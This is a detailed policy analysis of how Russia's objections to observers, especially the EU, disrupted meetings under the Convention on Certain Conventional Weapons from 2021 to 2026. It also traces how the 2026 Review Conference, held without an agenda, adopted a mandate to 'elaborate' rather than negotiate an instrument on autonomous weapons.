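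The order of speakers supports the same conclusion. Parties customarily speak before observers, but in 2022 the EU spoke second in the general debate, straight after the Non-Aligned Movement, and it also spoke before Russia when the meeting turned to the GGE's report. Human Rights Watch and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, spoke at the end of the general debate, so a segment for observers at the end of the day would have changed little for them. The EU would have lost an early speaking slot, which it used to present a common position for 27 parties before most of the others had spoken.

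In November 2022, at the parties' first annual meeting since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, the EU condemned the war. According to Løvold, it did so frequently in the following years. The EU also submits working papers in its own name. Before the 2025 annual meeting, the European Union (2025) filed one with eight non-member states, including Ukraine, on its priorities for the Review Conference.

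Russia's stated objection was to what the EU said. It does not seem to have argued that EU statements are unfair in themselves, though a state outside any such bloc might reasonably resent them. Each of the 27 members can speak for itself, so an EU statement gives the same governments an additional turn. Other groups of parties, including the Non-Aligned Movement, also make joint statements on top of their members' own.

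### Attempts at a compromise

Russia told the Preparatory Committee that the president of the annual conference on the amended mine protocol had come up with a workable solution. It called the proposal "constructive" and said that it had unfortunately not been well received, "especially by countries of the European Union". Russia did not describe the proposal or explain what the EU states disliked about it.

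The chair was probably Carlos Foradori of Argentina, who presided over what was then the most recent conference, on 11 November 2025. The United Nations' *Final document* (2025) records that this conference took up neither its agenda nor its rules of procedure because there was no consensus on them. The document does not mention a compromise.

The EU states' position can be inferred from the joint paper they all supported that same month. They wanted observers to participate fully, under the existing rules and practice. Any compromise acceptable to Russia would presumably have restricted when observers spoke or what they said, and the EU states had no obvious reason to accept restrictions on their own delegation when the rules already allowed it to take part. They may also have feared that any concession would become the starting point for the next demand, despite Russia's assurances about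 precedent. Russia's claim that the proposal was fair is hard to judge on this evidence. Its complaint about inflexibility is less persuasive, since Russia had itself rejected all of Villegas's proposals in 2023.

In September, Russia had urged the parties to settle the matter before the Review Conference so that it could begin without outstanding procedural questions. But delegates were still looking for a compromise over the weekend of 14 and 15 November, and Løvold reported on the Sunday evening that the dispute remained unresolved.

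### Criticism of the war, or delay

Russia may have been trying either to stop the EU from criticising the war in Ukraine or to delay rules on autonomous weapons.

The first is the reason Russia gave, and its behaviour at other meetings supports it. It set similar conditions at the annual conferences on mines and on explosive remnants of war, where stopping business did not delay a protocol on autonomous weapons. In September 2026, once it had put its conditions about accusations on the record, it let the Preparatory Committee go ahead, even though autonomous weapons were on the agenda.

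But limits on observers would have done little to shield Russia from criticism, because the parties make the same accusations. In a joint paper for the 2025 annual meeting, 41 states, including every EU member except Hungary, condemned the invasion as illegal and unprovoked (Albania and others, 2025). The EU still managed to speak during the 2024 blockade. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties*, it spoke on the second day, when the meeting was in informal mode, immediately after Ukraine delivered a joint statement for 46 states. If Russia's aim was to reduce the criticism, it did itself serious diplomatic harm for a small reduction. It may have cared more about the principle that an organisation that is not a party should not judge a state that is.

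Russia's known opposition to a treaty is the first reason to think it wanted delay. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Reuters report from the day the conference opened, said that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules. By the last night, according to Løvold, Russia's head of delegation was reportedly saying that Moscow had given no instructions that would allow agreement to "negotiations" of any kind. A government that opposes negotiations loses nothing when a conference spends its first days on procedure, but those who want a new mandate lose time they need to draft it.

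Russia has also blocked discussion of other weapons. It blocked an agenda item on incendiary weapons at the 2021 Review Conference, as Varella recounts. The European Union said in a 2025 paper that "a few countries, including the Russian Federation" had blocked discussions on mines other than anti-personnel mines. This weakens the argument from the two annual conferences, because Russia also had reasons to avoid a debate about mines. In a November 2025 paper, Australia demanded an end to "obstructionist tactics" that had prevented formal debate in the CCW. Varella and Acheson wrote in 2023 that heavily militarised states were using procedural issues to block progress. Both sources described the effects of the tactics without direct evidence of Russia's intent.

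Russia also did not need a procedural dispute to stop negotiations. It could refuse its consent to the mandate at the end of the week, and it did. Its record in 2023 also counts against the theory that it was trying to delay negotiations. That November it refused to confirm the rules of procedure, but at the same meeting it joined the consensus that gave the GGE its new mandate on autonomous weapons. The United States was just as wary of binding rules, but saw no need to restrict observers in order to resist them.

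Even a state that already has a veto can benefit from a dispute over procedure. The dispute reduces the time the state has to spend defending its position on the weapons themselves, and it can move the discussion out of public view. In 2023 the parties excluded observers and considered the GGE's mandate entirely in private, so campaigners could not see which governments had weakened it.

The evidence that Russia wanted to curb the EU is more direct, since it comes from Russia's own words over several years and from meetings unrelated to autonomous weapons. The evidence that it wanted delay is mostly that it stood to benefit. The two aims are compatible. If the other parties accepted Russia's conditions, it would hear less from the EU, and if they refused, the conference would lose time that only the supporters of a treaty needed.

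## Earlier disputes over observers, 2021 to November 2026

Russia had been holding up CCW meetings on procedural grounds since at least March 2022, and from November 2023 its stated reason was the participation of observers. Some of these meetings dealt with autonomous weapons, others with mines or unexploded munitions. Most still reached some decisions, usually on the dates and costs of the next year's work.

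In the table, "mines conference" means the annual conference on the amended mine protocol. A dash means that accounts of the meeting do not cover the point.

| Meeting | In dispute | Time lost | Format | Decided all the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review Conference, 13–17 December 2021 | Future talks on incendiary weapons | None at the opening | Formal | Ten days of GGE talks in 2022 |
| GGE, 7–11 March 2022 | Agenda | Two of five days | Informal from the third day | Nothing until July |
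| Annual meeting, 16–18 November 2022 | Incendiary weapons; length of GGE talks | None at the opening | Formal | Ten days of GGE talks in 2023 |
| Annual meeting, 15–17 November 2023 | Rules of procedure | One of three days | Informal | New GGE mandate |
| Protocol V and mines conferences, 11 and 12 November 2024 | — | All discussion of substance | — | — |
| Annual meeting, 13–15 November 2024 | Rules of procedure | Most of one day in three | Informal | Dates for 2025 |
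| Mines conference, 11 November 2025 | Agenda and rules | — | — | Final document |
| Annual meeting, 12 November 2025 | Nothing on the day | Two of three planned days | 31 minutes, no general debate | Dates of the GGE and Review Conference |
| Preparatory Committee, 7–9 September 2026 | Conditions on observers | A few minutes | Formal | Rules confirmed |
| Protocol V and mines conferences, 12 and 13 November 2026 | Agendas, rules and organisation of work | — | — | — |

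### The 2021 Review Conference

Observers spoke in formal session throughout the Sixth Review Conference. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference* lists the EU 23rd in the general debate, ahead of Germany, Japan and the United States. In Main Committee II, which dealt with autonomous weapons, the Red Cross spoke before all but two of the parties. Campaign groups spoke near the end of the general debate, but in Main Committee I eight of them gave a joint statement while 13 parties had yet to speak. The 2006 version of the rules lets such groups speak only in plenary, so by 2021 practice seems to have been more permissive than the rules.

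The dispute at this conference was over incendiary weapons. About 20 countries wanted time to examine Protocol III, which covers these weapons, and Ireland proposed informal consultations on it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Russia refused the consultations, even though they would not have changed the protocol, and also refused a separate agenda item on incendiary weapons for future meetings.

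In *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, Ray Acheson, the director of Reaching Critical Will, says the Russian delegation kept repeating "our position has not changed" on the last day. Acheson writes that Russia's objections also led the conference to drop three days of talks on mines other than anti-personnel mines and a reference to the harm done by cluster munitions. Acheson blames Russia, but Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2022) report that Cuba also opposed the Irish proposal. The conference did agree to condemn any use of incendiary weapons against civilians.

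The GGE received ten days of meetings for 2022. In 2021 it had met for about 20 working days, according to a table from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

Russia achieved all this by objecting to draft text at the end of the week. It did not need to delay the opening, and it did not object to the observers.

### The expert group in March 2022

The GGE met on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia would not let it begin formal work. Russia objected that sanctions made it hard for its experts to travel from Moscow, which it called discrimination. *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022) recounts Switzerland's reply that it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. Germany said the absence of experts from Moscow was Russia's own choice. The United Kingdom recalled that it and a few other states had not held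 up the Review Conference three months earlier, when pandemic rules kept them away.

The argument took two of the five days. From 9 to 11 March the group met informally and, at Russia's insistence, without a webcast. Observers did not cause this dispute, but it hurt them more than most, because only campaigners in Geneva could follow the talks. Acheson's account of those three days is therefore second-hand.

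Delegates still discussed three proposals. The United States and five allies had proposed a list of principles and good practices, the United Kingdom had proposed a guide to how existing law applies, and ten states, including Argentina and the Philippines, had proposed a plan for a new protocol. The chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, then held further informal meetings in April and June.

The group finally adopted its agenda and confirmed its rules on 25 July, the first day of its second session, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The report gives no reason for the delay or for its end. It records that the group debated the substance in formal session only on 25 and 26 July, and spent the rest of that week on the draft report. Formal debate on autonomous weapons therefore took up at most two of the ten days allotted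 for the year. The group's main recommendation was to continue its work and "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

At the end of March a UN working group on cyber security also moved to informal mode, in this case because states disagreed about the participation of outside organisations. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* (2022), Russia was willing to consider the arrangements that another UN group, on conventional ammunition, had used. Austria objected that states had agreed not to treat those arrangements as a precedent. The parallel with the CCW is loose. Russia seemed to support one proposal that failed, as did France, Egypt and others, so it was not simply the state refusing to agree.

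### The annual meeting of November 2022

The parties' annual meeting opened normally on 16 November 2022 and began its general debate the same day. The EU spoke about the war and the campaign groups made statements in that debate. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch also commented on the GGE's report, as did the campaign Stop Killer Robots the next day. Observers do not appear to have spoken in formal session at an annual meeting since.

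Observers were already losing access to meetings outside the plenary. In *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, Acheson (2022) complained that Russia had repeatedly kept campaign groups out of "informal" meetings that used to be open to them. This mattered much more a year later, when the whole annual meeting became informal.

On substance, Russia again refused any discussion of incendiary weapons. For the first time since 2011, the final report did not mention them. Most parties wanted the GGE to meet for 20 days in 2023, but Russia held it to ten.

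Delegates spent most of the last morning on the wording of the report. The recording log for the United Nations' *Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2022) shows Russia taking the floor 17 times in two and three-quarter hours, and Cuba 12 times. The log lists only names and times, not what either country argued. Still, the counts suggest that Acheson exaggerated in describing the CCW as turning into a "one-state forum". Acheson's own editorial also reports that Israel had joined Russia in rejecting talks on Protocol III.

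### November 2023: the first meeting blocked over observers

On the first day of the annual meeting of 15 to 17 November 2023, the parties adopted the agenda, but Russia then refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless observers spoke only in informal mode. According to Varella and Acheson, at least 22 delegations defended the existing practice, including the United States, Japan and Mexico. The argument lasted all day, and the meeting then continued informally. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* called this "unprecedented".

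The United Nations final report attributes the failure to a lack of consensus and does not mention Russia or the argument about observers. But the campaigners' account of the cause is reliable, because Russia itself has said the parties have been discussing the question since 2023.

The final report also lists two plenary meetings. The parties adopted the agenda at the first and the final report at the second. Informal mode therefore covered only the debate between those meetings, and the parties could still take decisions without having confirmed their rules. They decided everything by consensus anyway, so nobody had reason to challenge a decision if no party objected to it.

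The missing rules were a more serious problem for observers, because Chapter X is the written basis for their presence. Seventeen non-governmental organisations, the EU, the Red Cross and three other bodies had come to Geneva for the meeting. On the last day, observers could not stay in the room for the talks on the draft report, which included the new GGE mandate.

Russia in effect got what it had asked for. Observers spoke only in informal mode, as did everyone else. The parties still agreed on a mandate for the GGE to draft elements of an instrument, and they set its dates for 2024.

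### November 2024: informal again

The dispute over observers probably also disrupted two protocol conferences in November 2024. The parties to Protocol V were due to meet on 11 November and the parties to the amended mine protocol on 12 November. Varella reports that later that week France, Italy, Ukraine and the United States expressed regret that neither conference had been able to discuss substance. Varella does not give the cause, but Russia told the United Nations Preparatory Committee in 2026 that the parties had also been debating observers at both of these annual conferences.

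The annual meeting of the parties opened on 13 November with Yuri Sterk of Bulgaria presiding. Russia set new conditions for confirming the rules, and at least eleven states rejected them. Belarus, a close ally of Russia, spoke twice, according to Reaching Critical Will's speaker list, and Varella does not name it among the opponents. After several hours of closed consultations, Sterk announced that the parties could not confirm the rules. The meeting continued informally, and UN Web TV, which normally broadcasts such meetings, did not carry it.

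Observers could still speak, but only to the delegates in the room and not to the public. The EU, the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch, Article 36 (a British group that works on weapons law) and Stop Killer Robots all took part in the debate, which had to fit into the time left after the first day. Human Rights Watch complained that the GGE's consultations that year had separated observers from the parties.

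The parties spent much of the last day arguing about how the report should describe the first day. Russia wanted it to state clearly that the parties had decided to move to informal mode. Most speakers called the move a practical arrangement that the chair had proposed because there was no consensus on the rules. The wording mattered because a recorded decision would have made every party responsible for the change, and Russia could have cited it the next time.

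The final wording was a compromise. It described the proposal as the chair's, made in the absence of consensus, but added that it was "not objected to and thus accepted by the High Contracting Parties". It also stated that this did not set a precedent. The meeting then fixed the GGE's dates for 2025 and those of the next annual meeting.

### Why the 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes

The 2025 annual meeting was supposed to run from 12 to 14 November. The United Nations (2025) issued a programme on 17 September that still had delegates hearing from the GGE's chair and discussing the convention's finances on the second day. But Arthur Kafeero of Uganda, who presided, told the parties that he had been nominated on the understanding that the meeting would last only one day.

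Varella records no public statement by Kafeero linking this condition to the dispute about observers, but the two were probably connected. The annual meetings of 2023 and 2024 had each lost about a day at the opening, and whoever presided in 2025 could expect the same. Russia had little to gain from restricting who spoke at a meeting that went straight to its final report. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2025) includes statements only from Kafeero and the United States.

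The parties agreed on the essentials, including the GGE's two sessions in 2026 and the dates of the Review Conference, and gave up everything else. The observers and nearly all the parties lost their turn to speak. States that wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons could not make their case aloud, so Brazil's joint statement from the September GGE session was submitted as a working paper, by then with the support of 44 states.

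The conference on the amended mine protocol had met a day earlier without taking up its agenda or its rules. Its organisers seem to have expected difficulties. The papers that UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, published for the conference include an "informal indicative schedule" and a draft of the final document that delegations had received a week in advance. Having a draft meant the parties could close the meeting properly even if they had been unable to open it. The office's list for that year's Protocol V conference contains the same two items.

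### The Preparatory Committee of September 2026

The preparatory committee for the Review Conference met from 7 to 9 September 2026 and opened with almost no delay. Julian Thöni had circulated the agenda in June and consulted the parties on it in July, and the committee adopted it without comment. This account of the opening relies on a machine-generated United Nations transcript.

Thöni then asked the parties to confirm the rules "with the understanding" that he would keep discussions focused on the matter before the committee. Doing so was the president's ordinary duty and applied to parties and observers alike, but his statement also gave Russia some assurance that discussions would stay relevant before Russia had asked for any.

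Russia accepted the rules subject to its own, much more detailed understanding about observers, which it said set no precedent. Thöni promised to use his powers "while upholding the rights of delegations", and the parties confirmed the rules without settling whether Russia's conditions applied. Russia could therefore argue that it had agreed only on its own terms, while the EU could reply that the committee had never adopted them.

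Observers fared better than at either of the blocked annual meetings. They could speak in formal session on every agenda item, with a live broadcast in the UN's six official languages. But they had to wait until the parties had finished on each item, whereas in 2021 the EU and the Red Cross had both spoken ahead of many parties.

This result encouraged the supporters of observers, since Russia had consented and the subject included autonomous weapons. But Russia had tied its consent to the meeting's technical nature, and it gave no sign of accepting the same arrangement in November.

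### The conferences of 12 and 13 November 2026

Two months later, Russia set stricter terms at the conferences of the parties to Protocol V, on Thursday 12 November, and to the amended mine protocol, on Friday 13 November. According to Løvold, Russia would agree to the agenda, the rules and the organisation of work only if there were limits on when observers could speak. The other parties refused, and both conferences ended without adopting their agendas.

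Løvold writes that they closed "without even adopting their agendas". The official record of the mines conference shows that the same thing had happened a year earlier, though Løvold seems to present it as a new low. This time, the Review Conference was due to begin the following Monday, with the same parties, the same disagreement and a much larger decision to make.

The two conferences review what governments are doing about mines, booby-traps and unexploded munitions. In 2025 their papers included a report on improvised bombs, an analysis of national reports and cost estimates for the next year. None of this concerned autonomous weapons, and the parties most affected by the loss were countries with contaminated land, a complaint Niger had made in 2024.

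### Why the earlier meetings were a poor guide to November

When the Review Conference opened, the dispute over observers was three years old and had stopped work at several conferences on mines and munitions. The tactic predates the 2026 proposal to negotiate a protocol, though the proposal may have given Russia another reason to block the agenda.

The other parties never accepted Russia's conditions, but they worked around them by meeting informally, cutting the debate or preparing the final document in advance. These arrangements let them take the decisions that the convention needed to keep running. They also meant that Russia lost little by obstructing, because the parties still agreed on the next year's work and the EU's statements no longer appeared in the formal record. The parties said that the 2024 arrangement set no precedent and that the short format of 2025 was "without prejudice"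 to later meetings, yet they needed another workaround each year.

This was tolerable for an annual meeting, which at minimum has to agree on only a list of dates and a budget. But the Review Conference had to agree on a new mandate for the GGE, which meant days of drafting between governments that disagreed about the group's purpose. The parties had agreed on a mandate under a procedural blockade once before, in 2023, when they lost the first day and then settled the text in private. They succeeded by leaving open what kind of instrument the group was working towards. In November 2026, the states that wanted a treaty were asking for a mandate that would settle that question.

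## The blocked opening and a conference without an agenda

Julian Thöni opened the Seventh Review Conference on Monday 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties went the whole week without one. They also adopted no rules of procedure and did not formally review the convention. Early on Saturday they nevertheless adopted a final document that gave the GGE a new mandate.

### Monday 16 November

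On the Sunday evening, Løvold had already reported that diplomatic sources expected Russia to object and thought this could delay substantive discussion by a day or more. He wrote that the conference could in theory end on Friday without discussing any substantive question.

The parties must have confirmed Thöni as president before the dispute began, since he presided over the conference. Russia then withheld its consent to the agenda.

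Arete News reported that evening that the confrontation arose from a dispute over observers' rights. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) cites a Euronews report that Russia had objected to the participation of observers, including the EU and civil society groups. Russia was probably making the same demand as on the previous Friday, when it wanted observers confined to a single segment at the end of the day.

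Russia is the only state that these reports name as blocking the agenda. Arete News indexed its article under eleven parties besides Russia and Switzerland, including Belarus, Cuba, India, Israel, Austria, Ireland and Ukraine. But the index terms don't show which side each took, and some countries may be listed for their views on the weapons. The most likely opponents of Russia's terms are the states that had rejected them the week before, including Ireland, Germany, the United Kingdom, Panama and the United States.

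The American position shows why the disputes over observers and the mandate must be treated separately. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, names the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of binding measures. That does not mean either country supported Russia in blocking the agenda, and the United States had criticised Russia's conditions on observers only days earlier.

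Thöni had few options after attempts to find a compromise failed over the weekend. If he had overruled Russia from the chair, Russia could have blocked the final document later. He could also have kept the formal meeting open and continued arguing about the agenda, but that might have used up the week.

The conference instead switched to informal discussions, as the annual meetings of 2023 and 2024 had done. UNA-UK, an advocacy organisation that EconoTimes cites, said that Russia's objections on 16 November had forced the switch. The formal meeting therefore seems to have lasted less than a day. It is unclear whether Thöni proposed the switch himself, as the chair had done in 2024.

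### How delegates came to discuss the mandate

Without an agenda, the conference could not formally assign the question of autonomous weapons to Main Committee II. Delegates could still discuss a text without a committee, as long as they did not try to adopt it.

They also had texts to discuss. A proposed mandate to negotiate a protocol was already among the conference documents when Løvold wrote on the Sunday. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the United States submitted a working paper dated 4 November, and the seven states that wanted negotiations submitted theirs on 13 November, the Friday before the conference. The Non-Aligned Movement filed a paper urging the parties to pursue a binding instrument.

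For a year, the parties had expected to discuss autonomous weapons at the Review Conference. At their annual meeting in November 2025, they set the conference dates and recommended a provisional agenda, according to the Chinese text of the meeting's final report (United Nations, 2025). Russia joined the consensus on that report. Its objection to the agenda on 16 November 2026 concerned observers, so it did not commit Russia to opposing discussion of autonomous weapons.

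By Tuesday, when Pakistan spoke of the conference's defining decision, governments were addressing the mandate. Løvold writes that earlier in the week a clear majority backed the proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a looser test than the support claimed in the coalition's title.

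By Thursday evening delegates had moved from general positions to bracketing disputed wording, which is ordinary drafting practice and needs no agenda.

### Who could hear the debate

After the public opening, much of the conference took place out of public view. The title of Løvold's report on the blocked agenda begins "AI weapons talks go off-camera after", and by Friday afternoon he was describing a closed-door meeting. In 2024, too, sessions held in informal mode were not broadcast on UN Web TV.

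Løvold's articles show how much harder this made it to establish what governments had said. His 15 November report on the previous week's protocol conferences links to UN transcripts that show when each delegate spoke. The transcripts are machine-made and can contain errors, but anyone can check them against the recording. His account of the last days of the Review Conference relies instead on what delegates "murmured" in the hallways and what Russia "reportedly" said. He works for an organisation that wants a treaty, and readers have little they can use to check his account of those days.

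Two days after the conference, 日本時事新聞 listed Japan among the participants but similarly could not find in the published documents what Japan had said there, so it relied on a paper the Japanese government had sent to the UN in May 2024. Russia's position was widely reported, but voters in a country with a less prominent role might be unable to find out what their government had argued for.

The evidence on observers is indirect. EconoTimes quotes an EU statement in favour of an "ambitious negotiating mandate" that left the legal form open, but the article does not show whether or when an EU delegate delivered the statement in the room. Russia had blocked the agenda over whether and when observers could speak.

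According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the Red Cross argued in a working paper that the GGE had failed to agree on specific prohibitions or limits and had only reaffirmed general principles of humanitarian law. It added that a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable had wide support but did not appear in the group's final text. Russia had not tried to prevent such papers, though its September terms would have limited their content.

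Observers seem to have known how the debate was going. On 21 November the Red Cross said that an overwhelming majority of states at the conference had expressed support for negotiations, which it called a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots could already count positions by the middle of the week. Either the two organisations' representatives heard at least some of the statements, or friendly governments passed them on. The first explanation is plausible because observers spoke in informal mode at the 2024 meeting. By Friday, however, the drafting was behind closed doors, much as in 2023, when observers had to leave the room for the talks on the final report.

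If so, campaigners could follow the stage when governments stated their positions and a majority sided with the campaigners, but not the stage when those governments made concessions.

The lack of a public record could also matter in 2027, when the GGE meets to carry out its mandate. Delegations often settle on vague wording because each can read it in its own way. They may then disagree about what the parties meant and have no official record of the informal talks to consult.

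### What the conference left undone

The United Nations has posted the final document as the parties adopted it. 日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of the document, and the table follows that account.

| Business | Result |
|---|---|
| Agenda | Not adopted |
| Rules of procedure | Not adopted |
| Review of how the convention and its protocols are working | Not formally carried out |
| Opening part (preamble) of the final declaration | Left out for lack of agreement |
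| The GGE's elements | Endorsed |
| New mandate for the GGE | Adopted, for 2027 and 2028 |
| GGE meetings in 2027 | 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September, at an estimated cost of $348,700 |
| Staff supporting the convention | One more full-time post |
| Next annual meeting of the parties | 10–12 November 2027 |

The document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons. The final report of the 2023 meeting also omitted both. Anyone reading only the official text would learn that the conference had no agenda, but not that Russia was responsible or that the dispute was about observers.

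EconoTimes, by contrast, reported that the conference had "adopted a final declaration". It based this claim on a draft of the final report and published the article at 4.18 on Friday afternoon, Geneva time, while the conference was still going on. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that evening that the talks were heading into overtime. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays an account in the Guardian, puts the end just before five on Saturday morning, more than twelve hours after the EconoTimes article appeared.

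The draft misled EconoTimes because officials write such reports in advance, using the past tense for decisions the meeting has not yet taken. JURIST reports that delegates approved a revised draft, and 日本時事新聞 adds that they amended it orally first.

EconoTimes may still have been partly right. 日本時事新聞 reports only that the opening part of the declaration was dropped, which suggests that the rest survived in some form, perhaps as little more than the list of decisions. The parties adopted decisions about future work without the usual joint statement on the convention or a formal assessment of how it was working.

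The missing review does not change existing law. The five protocols still bind the same states, and the parties can raise problems at their annual meetings. But the last Review Conference was in 2021 and the next is due in 2031, so the parties may go ten years between formal reviews.

The parties to the amended mine protocol and Protocol V hold annual conferences, though both of that year's conferences had ended without agendas the week before. The protocols on undetectable fragments, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers have no annual conference of their own, so they have few other occasions for scrutiny. A review could have returned to incendiary weapons, for instance, or considered why only 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined the blinding-laser protocol by May 2026, a figure that 日本時事新聞 reports.

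A review might not have achieved much, since Russia had refused talks on incendiary weapons before and could have done so again. The loss is clearest for states that wanted to put a problem on the formal record even if they had no hope of new rules.

The blocked agenda does not fully explain the missing review. Delegates negotiated a mandate on autonomous weapons without an agenda, so they could in principle have negotiated conclusions on the existing protocols the same way. They may have tried and failed, as they evidently did with the preamble. Or they may have spent their limited time on the decision that mattered most to them, which would have been reasonable with the GGE's mandate expiring.

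### How many days Russia's objection cost

The conference lost nearly all of its formal debate. The only formal proceedings known to have taken place in the five days were the opening and the adoption of the final document.

The discussion of autonomous weapons lost much less time. Informal discussion replaced the formal meeting on Monday, and governments were speaking about the mandate by Tuesday. The delay was therefore at most one day, or a fifth of the scheduled time, and may have been only a few hours. The 2023 annual meeting lost a third of its time in the same way. Delegates may have moved faster in 2026 because they had used this workaround before and had already had most of the argument about observers the previous week.

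The delegates also worked long after the scheduled close. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) describes five days of talks and then hours of overnight negotiation. UN meetings in Geneva normally end at six in the evening, so a finish just before five in the morning would mean about eleven extra hours. An ordinary day has about six hours of meetings, so in hours alone the delegates more than recovered what they had lost on Monday.

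Late-night hours are less useful, however, especially to a delegation that reportedly lacked instructions to accept negotiations. According to Løvold, one of the last compromise texts went up on the screen at around two in the morning, or four in Moscow, a poor time to ask for new instructions. An extra day earlier in the week could have brought the talks to that point during office hours. But Moscow had known about the proposal before the conference and had opposed negotiations since at least September, so it is doubtful that its answer would have changed.

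### How a conference without an agenda could adopt a decision

The final document reportedly records that the parties had no agenda or rules, but also that they gave the GGE a new mandate. None of the published accounts explains how Thöni reconciled the two or what he said when he put the document to the conference. The two are probably compatible because neither the conference's authority nor its way of taking decisions depended on the missing agenda or rules.

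The conference met because the parties had decided in November 2025 to hold it and had set its dates and costs. They had also confirmed a president who could put a proposal to them. Article 8 of the convention, which provides for such conferences, binds the parties whether or not a particular meeting adopts rules.

The parties did not need the rules to take decisions either, because consensus in the CCW is a matter of practice. They could still follow that practice on Saturday morning. Thöni only had to put the final document to the meeting and see whether anyone objected.

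An agenda also protects delegations from unexpected decisions. A party that felt surprised could have refused to consent to the final document for that reason, but none did. The states that had argued about the mandate all week could hardly have claimed to be surprised by it.

The closest precedent was the November 2025 conference on the amended mine protocol, which had adopted a final document even though it had neither an agenda nor rules of procedure. The 2023 annual meeting is a weaker parallel, because it lacked only the rules. These precedents show that the parties had come to treat such decisions as valid, though most of the decisions concerned dates and budgets. The main exception was the 2023 mandate for the GGE.

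A state that later disliked the 2026 mandate might argue that a conference without an agenda or rules could not validly adopt one. Russia would be badly placed to argue this because it caused the defect and then joined the consensus on the decision. The other parties had the same opportunity to object.

日本時事新聞 dates the decision to 20 November, the last scheduled day, but the talks ended on the 21st. Diplomatic conferences that overrun often "stop the clock", treating the final session as part of the last official day, and the parties may have done that here. Nobody seems to have disputed the decision because of the discrepancy.

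The arrangement does not solve the procedural problem for later meetings. The GGE is due to meet on 1 March 2027. At its March 2022 session, a Russian objection to the agenda prevented any formal work. The group can again use the 2016 rules, since the failure to adopt rules in November 2026 did not abolish them. But the dispute over what those rules allow observers to do is unsettled, so Russia could raise it again on the first morning.

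## How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In March 2027, the GGE takes up a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. Four weeks before the parties adopted that mandate, the main draft in circulation would have had the group negotiate a protocol.

Most of the change happened in closed meetings between Thursday evening and Saturday morning. Only Løvold describes it version by version, and he is the only source for most of the intermediate versions. He was also campaigning on the text at the time. On the Friday he told Reuters, whose report The Straits Times carried, that one draft looked designed to keep the talks "trapped in the dysfunctional consensus process". Thöni himself confirmed the last step, saying some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*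 (2026), an AFP report.

### The September report as a starting point

The GGE's September report set out agreed elements but no agreed purpose for them. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft of the elements, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a single working system of arms and supporting technology. The group had accepted such wording only provisionally, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was.

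Løvold wrote in October that American and Russian representatives had used the September session to delete or dilute provisions with wide support. He quoted a person familiar with the talks who had described the process to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Campaign groups were accusing leading countries of stalling before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

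Governments that joined the consensus on the report also disagreed about what they had accepted. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the session, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The states that wanted a treaty regarded the same elements as a basis for negotiating one.

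### The rival plans

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had put forward their plan by 14 October, a month before the date on the official conference paper. As Løvold describes it, the GGE would have negotiated for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and given a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The seven left the content to the negotiators, who were to build on the September elements, and did not propose any particular ban.

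On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate on the same timetable, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

Schialer, who was to chair Main Committee II, released his own draft the next day. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the draft provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. The negotiations were still meant to produce a draft protocol. Schialer's plan gave delegates five more days in total than the seven states' plan but ended a year later. He and Thöni began consulting delegations in private on 28 October. Some governments thought his timetable too slow, and at the conference a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

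The United States preferred voluntary norms and wanted to leave controls largely to individual states, in line with humanitarian law. It also proposed a much longer timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian she rejected an American proposal of five years "to sort out a mandate", according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Her remark leaves unclear whether the GGE would have spent those years drafting a text or deciding whether to negotiate one. Either way, the work would have lasted until about the next Review Conference, in 2031.

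Russia is not reported to have offered a full draft of its own. It had asked for discussions instead of negotiations, and Løvold writes that Russia and the United States both preferred voluntary guidelines to a protocol. According to JURIST, Russia cited its 2024 working paper during the conference, in which it had argued that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

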